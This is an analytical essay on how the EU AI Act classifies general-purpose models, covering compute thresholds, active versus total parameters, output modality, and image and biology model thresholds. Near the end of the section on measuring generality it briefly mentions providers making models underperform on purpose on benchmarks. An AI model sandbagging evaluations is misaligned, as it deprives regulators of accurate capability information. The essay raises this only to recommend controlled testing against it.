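Factual recall is an exception. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested it in 100 open-weight models released from September 2023 onwards. Accuracy was about 15 points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters, but models of a given size did not improve over time, whereas the density trend would predict a gain of about 15 points a year. The paper attributes this to storing facts requiring a certain number of parameters, however good the training, while models have learned to reason with fewer. Parameter count therefore still indicates how much a model can know without looking it up, though this matters less once the model can search the web.

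A low parameter count is also poor evidence that a model lacks a particular skill. *How to Train Your Little Dragon* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model, specialised in writing optimisation scripts for graphics chips, that wrote a correct script on the first attempt 91 percent of the time. The best of the six other models compared, Anthropic's Opus 5, did so 64 percent of the time. A small model could be specialised in a dangerous skill with similar results.

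### Total and active parameters

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts. In each of these layers, a gate scores 256 experts for each token and selects eight, and one more expert handles every token. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that the experts in one layer have 11.3 billion parameters. Each expert has about 44 million, so a token uses about 400 million per layer. Across the whole model, each token uses 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters. This design lets a developer enlarge a model without a matching increase in computation.

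DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives very different results for the two counts:

| Count used | Parameters | Training compute | EU upper tier by presumption? | Chip utilisation this would require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No | 33% |
| Total | 671 billion | 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | 600% |

The last column shows that only the active parameter count can be right. DeepSeek reports that training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which have the same peak 16-bit speed as the H100. At full speed, the chips could have performed 9.9 × 10^24 operations in that time. DeepSeek did much of the work in a faster 8-bit format, but that only doubles the maximum, to about a third of the operations implied by the total parameter count.

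Erben and colleagues therefore tell developers to count only active parameters. The European Commission is less clear. Its short formula uses the total number of parameters and applies to "some dense" models. Dense models use every parameter for every token. None of the Commission's worked examples is a mixture-of-experts model. Its general method counts the operations in each pass through the model, so it includes only active parameters. A developer that put DeepSeek-V3's total into the short formula would overstate the model's compute 18-fold and might notify the Commission unnecessarily.

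Neither count ranks models reliably by capability. *Alibaba's latest flagship models are open weights MoE performers* compares three models from the Qwen3.5 series:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Overall performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 10 billion | Best |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | Middle |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | Weakest |

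The total count would put the 35-billion model above the 27-billion one, and the active count would put the 27-billion model first.

Counting total parameters instead of active ones can also make progress look larger than it was. The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks* reports that a 27-billion-parameter model scored 77.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, against 76.2 for a predecessor with 397 billion. But the predecessor activates only 17 billion parameters per token, while the newer model uses all 27 billion, so the newer model does more computation per token.

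### How large is a dataset?

A developer knows how many tokens it processed, but a token isn't a standard amount of information. An image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens if the software divides it into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, but 256 if the squares are 32 by 32. For video, the count also depends on how many frames per second the developer samples. A threshold of a trillion tokens would therefore represent different amounts of information for text, images and video, and developers could lower their count by dividing the data more coarsely.

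Even for text alone, dataset size is ambiguous when training repeats data. One of the European Commission's examples is a language model trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. Its dataset is 61 billion tokens, or about 10 trillion if repeats count, and a threshold of one trillion tokens would cover the model only if they do. Compute avoids this ambiguity because every pass takes the same number of operations, although the model probably learns less from the hundredth pass than from the first.

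Developers can also generate as much synthetic data as they can pay for, and Erben and colleagues note that auditors would struggle to spot it in a dataset. The public dataset UltraFeedback drew on 17 models, many of them closed. Developers may discard most of what they generate, so the size of the final dataset is a poor measure of the work that went into it.

The most basic problem is that the volume of data matters less than its quality. In spring 2025 the European Commission consulted on whether training compute was the best available metric for generality and capability. Microsoft answered in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. The German parliament's Lobbyregister lists Microsoft's position papers on the Act, including those it sent to the German government in June 2025, in *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche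 Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025).

Microsoft preferred capability tests, but among the simple quantities it chose compute over data. It called data "far less reliable" because a model's performance and risk depend on the quality of the data, not its volume. It added that methods for measuring the amount or quality of data have larger gaps than those for compute, and that providers must track compute anyway to calculate their energy use.

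Microsoft also wanted the Commission to stop counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. It argued that only part of a generated dataset usually enters the final training mix, and that developers can't isolate the compute behind that part. The Commission kept the requirement to count this compute for private data. Microsoft has an obvious interest in lighter rules, and the same paper asked for the upper threshold to rise to 10^26 FLOP, but its point about data quality is sound. Annex XIII lists the "quality or size" of the data but gives no way to measure quality, and a regulator that counted only tokens would treat a trillion tokens of spam the same as a trillion tokens of scientific papers.

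### Who can see the numbers?

Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model from its files. Companies usually keep the figure secret for closed models, as OpenAI does for GPT-5-mini, but the AI Office can request it because providers have to document their models' design.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* mainly presents a way for outsiders to estimate the size of a closed model from how many obscure facts it recalls. The estimate is rough because ten times more parameters adds only about 15 points of accuracy, so a model that scores 5 points above the norm for its size would look about twice as large as it is. A developer could also distort the estimate by adding or removing factual material in training.

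Dataset size is harder to observe, because even an open-weight model's files don't record how many tokens it was trained on. DeepSeek published its token count, but Erben and colleagues warn that many developers may regard theirs as a trade secret. The summary of training content that EU law requires follows a standard template, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*. Outsiders will learn more from the summary than they know now, but they can't check it without the data.

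### Checking compute and predicting who can run a model

Parameter count and dataset size are more useful for checking a compute declaration than as thresholds. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to *How to Train Your Little Dragon*. Each training token therefore takes about 6.2 × 10^11 operations, and the model would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens. Training would take 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, with as much data as DeepSeek-V3, and 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP with the 36 trillion tokens of the Commission's example. If the developer declared a figure below the threshold, the AI Office would know to ask for the token count and supporting evidence.

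Unlike training compute, the total parameter count also indicates what hardware can run a model. A mixture-of-experts model normally has to keep all its experts in memory, because it may use any of them for the next token. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* calculates that DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 1,250 gigabytes in 16-bit format. Running it in that format therefore requires at least sixteen H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Qwen3.5-4B takes up about 8 gigabytes, which fits on many gaming computers. Storing the parameters in 4-bit format would reduce the memory each model needs by three quarters, usually with some loss of quality.

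An open-weight model's parameter count gives a regulator an early idea of how many people could run it privately. A dense model with 37 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-V3's data, would have taken the same compute to train as DeepSeek-V3, but its parameters would fit on a single H100.

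## Does modality show whether a model is general-purpose?

The European Commission considers what a model produces, as well as its training compute, when judging whether the model is general-purpose. The EU needs to make this judgment because both tiers of its rules apply only to general-purpose models. Parameter count and dataset size do not show how many different things a model can do, and no official could list in advance every task a general-purpose model might do. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines therefore apply their working threshold of 10^23 FLOP only to models that can generate language (speech or text, including computer code), images from text, or video from text.

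The Commission calls this an "indicative criterion" and accepts exceptions. A model that meets it isn't general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that doesn't meet it is still general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

The Commission chose these modalities because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". It concedes that image and video models usually have narrower capabilities, but includes them because they can produce many kinds of visual content.

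### From the April draft to the July text

The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (April 2025) had a lower threshold and a different list of modalities.

| | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^22 FLOP | Over 10^23 FLOP |
| Output | Text or images | Language (text or audio), text-to-image, text-to-video |
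| Effect | Presumption that the provider can rebut | Indicative criterion with exceptions |
| Model that produces only speech | Not presumed general-purpose, but test results could show that it is | Meets the criterion |
| Model trained only on code | Presumed general-purpose, but probably too narrow | Meets the criterion; no example given |

Both thresholds come from the compute that developers typically use to train models with about a billion parameters. The AI Office based its draft on four such models, and the European Commission based the final text on eight. The Commission dropped two language models trained with 3 × 10^21 and 2 × 10^22 FLOP, explaining that academic or non-profit groups had trained the smaller models in the draft purely for research. It also added six larger models. The geometric mean of the examples' training compute rose from about 2.7 × 10^22 to 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

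The tenfold increase therefore reflects a decision about whom the law should cover, not a new finding about when models become general-purpose. Sparing university groups is a reasonable aim, but the range of tasks a model can do doesn't depend on whether a university trained it.

The legal wording also became weaker. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that the final version no longer mentions presumptions. In the draft, a text or image model below 10^22 FLOP was also presumed not to be general-purpose. The change probably matters little to the provider of a large chatbot, who would need strong evidence that the model is narrow under either version.

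The current text of the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* dates from July 2025. The Commission first approved it as a draft and now offers it in all 24 official EU languages. The *Guidelines* confirm that they guide enforcement but aren't legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act.

### Large models that do one thing

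The European Commission gives nine examples of models that are not general-purpose. One is a language model that took only 10^22 FLOP to train. The other eight took 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, but can do only a narrow set of tasks.

| What the model does | Output | Meets the criterion, according to the Commission? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes speech | Text | Yes |
| Reads text aloud | Speech | Yes |
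| Generates music from prompts and lyrics | Music with sung words | Yes |
| Generates sound effects | Sounds and some incoherent speech | Yes |
| Increases the resolution of images | Images | Yes |
| Fills in damaged or missing parts of images | Images | Yes |
| Plays chess or video games | Moves | No |
| Models weather or physical systems | Predictions | No |

Six of the Commission's eight examples meet the criterion and have to rely on the exception for narrow models. The Commission picked the examples to illustrate the exception, so this share isn't an error rate. But the examples show why output modality is only a proxy for generality. A transcription model can write fluent English on any subject, but the speaker has already chosen the words. A chatbot can do a wide range of tasks because it has to work out what to write.

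The models in the two image examples should not meet the criterion as worded, because a model can upscale or repair an image without generating one from text. The AI Office's draft covered any model that could generate images, and its upscaling example probably stayed in the text after the Commission narrowed the criterion. The models are outside the rules either way, but a provider who reads the examples could conclude that every image generator meets the criterion.

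The shortcut is still useful because a provider can apply it in minutes. Most models that produce language and took this much compute are chatbots or something similar, and a mistake does little harm because the lower tier's duties are light.

### Is making pictures one task or many?

Text-to-image models are the most debatable part of the criterion. The best argument for including them is that users can request a picture of almost anything. One model can design a logo, illustrate a children's book, sketch a kitchen and fake a photograph of a riot, jobs that used to require different specialists. Developers can also build the same model into many products. Recital 99 of the Act supports inclusion too, since it describes large generative models as typical general-purpose models and lists images among their outputs. Some image models can also edit pictures on request, so one model can do both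 upscaling and repair, which the Commission treats as separate narrow tasks.

The best argument against classing text-to-image models as general-purpose is that they perform a single task, turning a description into a matching picture, whatever the subject. Being able to draw a tax adviser doesn't enable a model to give tax advice. The Commission applies this reasoning to music models, treating lullabies, film scores and advertising jingles as one narrow set of tasks. Recital 99 doesn't explain why the Commission treats image models differently, since it lists audio as well as images.

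The argument against general-purpose status is stronger for a model that only turns text into pictures. If varied output were enough, the music model would be general-purpose too. The case for general-purpose status is much stronger for a model that edits images on instruction, because removing a scratch and redesigning a room are different operations as well as different pictures.

Copyright is a practical reason to cover image models even if they aren't general-purpose, but it applies to music models too, so it doesn't justify treating the two differently either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* justifies the lower tier's copyright duties on the grounds that training data contains vast amounts of material that may be protected. Image and music generators both learn from other people's work, whether or not they are general-purpose.

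The compute half of the test adds some uncertainty. The only image model among the Commission's eight examples took 200,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia A100s. At the 50 percent utilisation that the Commission assumed, this gives 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just over the threshold. At 45 percent, it would be 9.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and the model would fall below the threshold.

### Input and output carry different information

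Output modality is usually a better indicator of generality than input modality because it limits what a model can express. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the extreme case of a model that can output only a single bit. The model might answer yes-or-no questions correctly, but it couldn't set out an argument. It would still have only two possible answers if it could also process images and audio. If it could write sentences, it could in principle explain, translate and plan.

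Input matters mainly because it determines whether a user can give the model a new task. A chatbot and a transcription model both produce text, but only the chatbot takes instructions. Burden and colleagues would exclude any model that can't receive instructions for flexible tasks, although the instructions could be spoken or be a few worked examples. For image models, input is often a better guide than output. A text-to-image model and an upscaler both produce images, but a user can tell only the text-to-image model what to draw.

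Knowing both a model's input and output modalities isn't enough to tell whether it is general-purpose. A program that reads text aloud and an assistant that answers typed questions out loud both take text and produce speech, but the first repeats the user's words while the second has to find an answer.

### Cases the criterion handles badly

A robot model that turns camera images and spoken requests into motor commands fails the criterion however much compute was used to train it, because it produces no language, pictures or video. That is the right result for a model that only stacks boxes. But a model that could cook, clean and mend a bicycle on request would do a wide range of distinct tasks, and the Commission could cover it only through its exception for broad models. Some robot models start out as language models and can still answer questions in text, so they may already meet the criterion.

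Models that operate computers can generate text. Their output consists of clicks and keystrokes, and a model that can press keys can type a letter to a bank. A developer could describe this output as actions, but if the developer's label determined how the model was classified, a company could leave the scope of the rules by renaming the output.

The protein model ESM3 exceeds the compute threshold, and it represents the proteins it designs as strings of letters, which a very literal reader could call text. But the Commission's reason for singling out language doesn't apply, because people can't use amino acid sequences to hold a conversation or explain a rule. ESM3 is therefore probably outside the rules even if it is dangerous, but a test of generality can't be expected to identify dangerous narrow models.

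World models generate, frame by frame, a scene that responds as the user moves through it. One that starts from a written description produces video from text, so it meets the criterion if its training used enough compute. On a literal reading, the same model would not meet the criterion if it started from a photograph instead. If engineers use it to predict how objects fall and collide, its use also resembles modelling physical systems, which the Commission gives as an example of a narrow task. Its status should depend on how many kinds of task people can do with it, which its modalities don't show.

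The criterion is also awkward when a developer joins two components. Suppose a chess model took 10^24 FLOP to train and a small language model that explains its moves took 10^22. Neither meets the criterion alone, because the chess model produces no language and the language model used too little compute. Together they exceed 10^23 FLOP and produce language, though they can still only play chess and explain the moves. It is unclear whether they count as one model or as two models in one product, partly because, as Burden and colleagues point out, the Act doesn't define an AI model. If they count as one, the provider would have to rely on the exception for narrow models.

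Adding a modality to a large language model doesn't change the model's status, since it already meets the criterion for being general-purpose. It could matter if another company adds the modality. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Adding voice to a text model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10^22 FLOP, which is 1 percent of the original compute and far below that limit.

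### Measuring generality directly

Burden and colleagues propose testing what a model can do instead of inferring it from modality and compute. They start from 14 cognitive abilities that earlier researchers derived partly from theories of human intelligence, and select four that they consider most relevant to generality:

- attention and search, or finding the relevant items in a stream of information;
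- comprehension and compositional expression, or understanding ideas and putting them into words or another form;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, or generalising from examples and instructions;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

They admit that a different selection would be defensible. Their list leaves out physical interaction, for example, because many demanding tasks don't need it.

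The tests come from ADeLe, a collection of more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model uses a written scale to rate how much of each ability each question demands. A logic puzzle might rate 4 for reasoning and 1 for search. These ratings, called annotated demand levels, let researchers compare results from benchmarks of very different difficulty.

To find a model's reasoning ability, an evaluator groups the questions by their reasoning level and calculates the share the model answers correctly at each level. The evaluator leaves out questions that demand a higher level of some other ability, since the model might fail them for that reason. The ability score is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. If a model got 55 percent right at level 4 and 30 percent at level 5, a straight line between the two would put its score at 4.2.

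Burden and colleagues want to tie these levels to human performance, so that one person in ten could do a level-1 task and one in a thousand could do a level-3 task. Checking a level-5 task directly would take around 100,000 people, so they suggest testing people on easier questions and extrapolating.

The last step combines the scores into one measure of generality, and the method used can change whether a model counts as general-purpose. For example, a hypothetical model with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 has an arithmetic mean of 4.0, a geometric mean of 3.3 and a harmonic mean of 2.5, because the last two give low scores more weight. With a threshold of 3.5, the model would be general-purpose under the arithmetic mean but not under the other two. As an alternative to averaging, Burden and colleagues suggest requiring a model to reach the threshold in at least three of the four areas. The model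 would also qualify under that rule.

For the 15 language models in their illustration, the choice of average made little difference. GPT-4o's three means were 3.90, 3.87 and 3.84. The threshold mattered much more:

| Threshold (arithmetic mean) | Models that qualify | Lowest-scoring model that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 12 of 15 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 2.30 |
| 3.5 | 8 of 15 | LLaMA-3.2-90B, 3.63 |
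| 4.0 | 4 of 15 | A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, 4.13 |
| 4.5 | 1 of 15 | OpenAI's o1, 5.33 |

Burden and colleagues don't prescribe a threshold, but they write that a score of 4.0 matches what users and experts would intuitively call general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example. However, their table puts GPT-4o just below 4.0. Llama 3.1 405B scores 3.73, even though it was trained with about four times as much compute as the EU's threshold for the upper tier. A threshold of 4.0 would remove Llama from both tiers but keep a distilled model with 14 billion parameters in the lower one.

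That result suggests the scores mostly measure how difficult a task a model can manage. GPT-3.5-Turbo could write poems, summarise contracts and fix code, often badly, and most people would call that general. A threshold low enough to include it would also include a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The Act requires both range and competence, so the measure should include difficulty, but regulators would have to decide how much competence is enough. Setting a compute threshold of 10^23 involves the same decision, but leaves it implicit.

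For models that don't use text, the method is more flexible than the Commission's criterion. An evaluator would present each test in a form the model can handle, such as spoken questions for a speech model. Competence in one modality is enough, so a model that reasons well in text but poorly in speech gets credit for its reasoning in text. A robot model or a world model could qualify if it took instructions and its output could show the relevant abilities.

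Nobody has yet shown that this works in the disputed cases, because all 15 models in the illustration are language models. A tester could ask an image model to draw the next shape in a sequence or a blackboard with the answer to a sum, but a wrong drawing might mean that the model reasons badly or only that it draws badly. A model that only turns descriptions into pictures would probably score low on reasoning, which would support the view that it isn't general-purpose.

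Cost and manipulation are also obstacles to using benchmarks. The AI Office rejected benchmarks as the basis for classification in April 2025 because they were "too immature" and because the many small developers who have to check their status need something simple. To stop providers from making their models underperform on purpose, Burden and colleagues recommend controlled testing and restricted access to the questions. The European Commission says it may consider benchmarks in future. Benchmarks would be most useful for the exceptions, where a provider already has to show what its model can and can't do. A music company could submit test results to support a claim that its model is narrow, and the Commission could use the same tests on a robot model that produces no language but seems able to do almost any household job.

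## Why does the same number mean different things for text, image and multimodal models?

The first models to pass 10^25 FLOP were large language models, and developers of image and audio models use far less training compute. A threshold set near the highest compute used in one field can therefore miss every model in another, including models that people already misuse.

The table compares well-known models of each kind. Most figures are estimates from Epoch AI, whose list has no dedicated image generator newer than Stable Diffusion 3 (February 2024). For newer ones, the table takes chip-hours from technical reports and converts them to FLOP, assuming 30 percent utilisation. *Lens* (2026), a report on an image model from Microsoft, gives 192,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips for that model and 314,000 hours on the faster H800 for Alibaba's Z-Image. *SeFi-Image* (2026) gives 125,000 hours on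 A800s, which have the same peak speed as A100s.

| Kind | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal | Grok 4 (2025) | 5.0 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
| Multimodal | GPT-4o (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI |
| Text | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI |
| Text | Qwen3-Max (2025) | 1.5 × 10^25 | Epoch AI |
| Video | Movie Gen Video (2024) | 1.6 × 10^24 | Epoch AI |
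| Proteins | ESM3 (2024) | 1.1 × 10^24 | Epoch AI |
| Images | Parti (2022) | 5.1 × 10^23 | Epoch AI |
| Images | Z-Image (2025) | 3.4 × 10^23 | Chip-hours |
| Images | Lens (2026) | 6.5 × 10^22 | Chip-hours |
| Images | Stable Diffusion 1 (2022) | 5.0 × 10^22 | Epoch AI |
| Images | SeFi-Image (2026) | 4.2 × 10^22 | Chip-hours |
| Sound | AudioGen (2023) | 9.5 × 10^21 | Epoch AI |
| Speech recognition | Whisper (2022) | 4.2 × 10^21 | Epoch AI |
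| Voice imitation | VALL-E (2023) | 1.0 × 10^19 | Epoch AI |

These numbers are rough. Epoch AI considers its most reliable estimates accurate to within a factor of 3 and its speculative ones to within a factor of 30. It lists Movie Gen Video at 1.6 × 10^24 in one dataset and "slightly under" 10^25 in another. Still, the gap between Grok 4 and the largest image models is about a thousandfold, which is too wide for ordinary errors to explain.

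By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found no image, audio or biology model above 10^25 FLOP. It speculatively listed three video models above that level: OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3. It inferred their compute from the companies' supply of chips and from users preferring their videos to Movie Gen's.

### From pixels to tokens

Image generators usually rely on a separate network, called an autoencoder, that compresses each picture into a small grid of numbers known as latent codes. The generator learns to produce these codes, and the autoencoder turns them back into pixels. In Lens, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (2026) describes the Halcyon family of models, which uses 1,024 tokens for a picture of only 256 by 256 pixels, four times as many per pixel.

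Training compute depends mostly on the number of tokens and the size of the model, and image models have less of both. The first of two pre-training stages for Lens, an image model, ran for 400,000 steps of 3,072 images each, or about 1.3 trillion image tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and used 37 billion parameters for each token, compared with at most 3.8 billion in Lens. DeepSeek-V3's training therefore took over a hundred times as much compute as that stage.

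A video usually has many more tokens than a single image. According to vionwinnie's *Image & Video Generation Models*, Sora compresses video along the time dimension and then works on patches that span both space and time. Suppose a ten-second clip has 160 frames of 1,024 tokens each, and the autoencoder merges every four frames into one. The compressed clip has 40,960 tokens, 40 times as many as a single image. If the model compares every token with every other, it makes 1,600 times as many comparisons. The usual parameter formula leaves out those comparisons, so it can greatly underestimate the compute used to train a video model.

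### Learning to remove noise

Most image and video generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise instead of predicting the next token. In the version that Lens uses, the training software picks a random number *t* between 0 and 1 and mixes the picture's latent codes with random noise:

noisy picture = (1 − *t*) × picture + *t* × noise

The model receives the mixture and a caption, and estimates the difference between the noise and the original picture. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step. Lens does this in 20 steps and 3.15 seconds on an H100 chip, while a distilled version takes 4 steps and 0.84 seconds.

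Regulators can count training operations the same way for language and image models, but they can't compare what those operations achieve. A diffusion model's loss measures how badly it estimates noise, and no formula converts that into a language model's loss. Regulators therefore can't use the scaling laws for language models to identify the image model that corresponds to a language model trained with 10^25 FLOP, and there may not be one. Predicting text well requires some grasp of facts, arguments and code, whereas removing noise from images mainly requires learning what things look like.

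Models of the same modality can also be trained in different ways. Halcyon generates pictures much as a language model generates text, so a threshold written for diffusion models would not cover it. Its vocabulary has 64,000 image tokens and 16,384 text tokens. Its largest version has 3.8 billion parameters and took roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train on about 100 million captioned pictures.

### Borrowed components

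An image model's compute figure can also look small because its developer reused other models. Microsoft trained only the part of Lens that removes noise. It took the autoencoder from another image model and used an unmodified copy of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI language model, to process prompts. Training gpt-oss-20b took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is more than eight times the compute used to train Lens itself.

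Much of the image generator's ability came from the existing language model it used. In Microsoft's experiments, stronger language models made the generator's training converge faster. They also let a generator trained only on English captions follow prompts in other languages, such as Chinese and French.

Another language model, GPT-4.1, wrote captions averaging 109 words for all 800 million training pictures. *Lens* reports that its model used 19.3 percent of Z-Image's compute, but this figure excludes the captioning because future models can reuse the captions. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.1's size, but a model that used 100 billion parameters per token would need about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to write the captions, a third of what Microsoft used to train Lens.

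On the most natural reading, the European Commission's narrow count for the 10^23 threshold excludes the earlier training of gpt-oss-20b, which leaves Lens below the threshold at 6.5 × 10^22. The broader count for the upper tier includes that training and would put Lens at about 6.1 × 10^23, even without counting the captions. Both figures are valid, but they differ by a factor of more than nine, so a regulator comparing image models has to use the same count throughout.

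### Stable Diffusion and the 10^23 threshold

Stable Diffusion was one of the first powerful image generators that anyone could download. The model card for its first version, from 2022, reports about 150,000 hours on A100 chips. At 30 percent utilisation, this gives:

150,000 × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is half the EU's working threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models and 1/200 of the threshold for the upper tier. To reach 10^23 FLOP, the chips would have needed to run at about 59 percent utilisation, which is near the top of the usual range for utilisation.

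People have widely misused image models of this class, especially to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. Even if the AI Act had existed in 2022 and Stable Diffusion had passed 10^23 FLOP, the Act's lower tier wouldn't have prevented this. That tier's duties are mostly paperwork and don't include safeguards against abusive pictures.

Lowering the threshold until it covers every usable image generator isn't practical. *Asuka-FM* (2026) describes a 206-million-parameter model that generates 512 by 512 pixel images. Training took 161 hours on one gaming graphics card and cost about $53. The main network used 6.6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^23. The model probably can't match the best generators, but a general threshold low enough to include it would also include BERT-Large, a 2018 language model that used four times as much compute.

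### Which harms need a large model?

A fake nude or a forged photograph has to look real, and a model can learn to make one without being able to reason or plan. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in December 2026 that US adults recognised pictures from early Midjourney models as AI-generated about 71 percent of the time, but pictures from models released since 2025 only 54 percent of the time, which is close to guessing. Voice imitation can require even less compute than image generation. Microsoft's VALL-E can copy a speaker from a three-second recording, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used a millionth of the compute at the EU's upper threshold.

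The clearest examples of AI helping with cyberattacks involve much larger models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. The evidence is less direct for biological and chemical weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons.

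Epoch AI's estimates for three Claude models released in the first half of 2025 range from 3.4 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, all above the EU's upper threshold. A compute threshold therefore works much better for these dangers than for sexual deepfakes. The protein model ESM3 may be an exception, if Qureshi and colleagues are right about its dangers.

A large multimodal model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP may produce fake photographs as well as attack code. But stricter duties for that model do not restrict a small image generator that produces equally convincing fakes.

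### A ban with no size threshold

In July 2026 the European Union added a ban on "nudifier" systems to the AI Act. It covers systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Paul, Weiss.

Providers may not sell or release a system intended for this purpose. If people could foreseeably and repeatedly use a general image generator to make such material, providers also may not release it without reasonable safety measures, such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse and filtering its outputs. The law doesn't prohibit developing the ability to generate images. Organisations that use AI break the ban only if they set out to create the prohibited material.

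None of these conditions depends on training compute, parameters or company size. A nudifier built on a model that cost $53 to train is as illegal as one built on a model that cost $50 million. They fit the harm much better than a compute threshold, because the victim's injury doesn't depend on how much computation went into making the picture.

The disadvantage is that providers must decide for themselves which misuse is foreseeable and which safeguards are adequate, whereas a compute threshold would give them a number. Enforcement may also be difficult. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so it is mostly left to criminal law to deal with someone who makes such pictures privately with an open-weight model. The ban is only days old, and there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

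### Where multimodal models fit

A multimodal model usually has one training compute total covering all modalities. The developer may know how many text and image tokens it used, but the same parameters often process both, so training on images can also change how the model handles text. Dividing the total by modality would produce precise figures, but there may be no correct way to divide it.

Most of the total can also be compute inherited from earlier models. OpenVLA, a robot model from 2024, combines the language model Llama 2 7B with two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Epoch AI estimates 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP for OpenVLA and a combined 9.6 × 10^22 for its three components, so learning to control robots accounts for about a tenth of the total. Stable Diffusion also uses a text encoder that another developer trained, but Epoch's figure matches the chip-hours used to train Stable Diffusion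 alone. Epoch's dataset therefore includes inherited compute in some figures but not in others.

A company's product design can also affect a model's tier. Suppose a developer has a text model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and wants it to generate pictures. If it continues training the same model on images with another 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, and EU law presumes systemic risk above 10^25. If it instead uses the 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a separate image model and has the text model pass requests to it, both models stay below the threshold, though users might not notice any difference.

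### Should each modality have its own threshold?

One of the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each modality. The annex gives no values for these thresholds and doesn't require them to be amounts of compute.

The best argument for separate thresholds is that under a common one, models are judged against other types of model instead of their own competitors. Z-Image was a leading open image generator, but its training used about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a thirtieth of the compute at which EU law presumes systemic risk. If regulators want to examine the most advanced image, video or voice models before release, they need lower thresholds for them.

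However, threshold values that stay useful are hard to find. One option is to cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest run in its modality. Parti is the largest image model in the table, so the threshold for images would be 5.1 × 10^22 FLOP. That would include Lens but exclude Stable Diffusion 1 and SeFi-Image by less than the error in the estimates. Image training is also getting more efficient. Lens performs about as well as Z-Image with a fifth of the compute, so a threshold that suited Z-Image would already be too high for its competitors.

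Capability thresholds would avoid the problem with compute, but Epoch AI found no standard benchmarks for leading image and video models. Realism is not very useful as a measure because people can hardly tell recent models' pictures from photographs. Every additional modality would also need its own definition and regular reviews. Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to be ready to replace a metric as well as update its value, and doing that for five or six modalities would be a lot of work for a small agency.

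A threshold for biological data is easier to defend because it targets a particular danger, and DNA and protein sequences are easy to recognise in a dataset. Executive Order 14110 set one at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. The biological threshold would have affected few models. In Epoch AI's list, two dedicated biology models, ESM3 and xTrimoPGLM, are above 10^23, while AlphaFold 3 is below it at 4.1 × 10^22. But there was little evidence that biological models become dangerous at 10^23 in particular.

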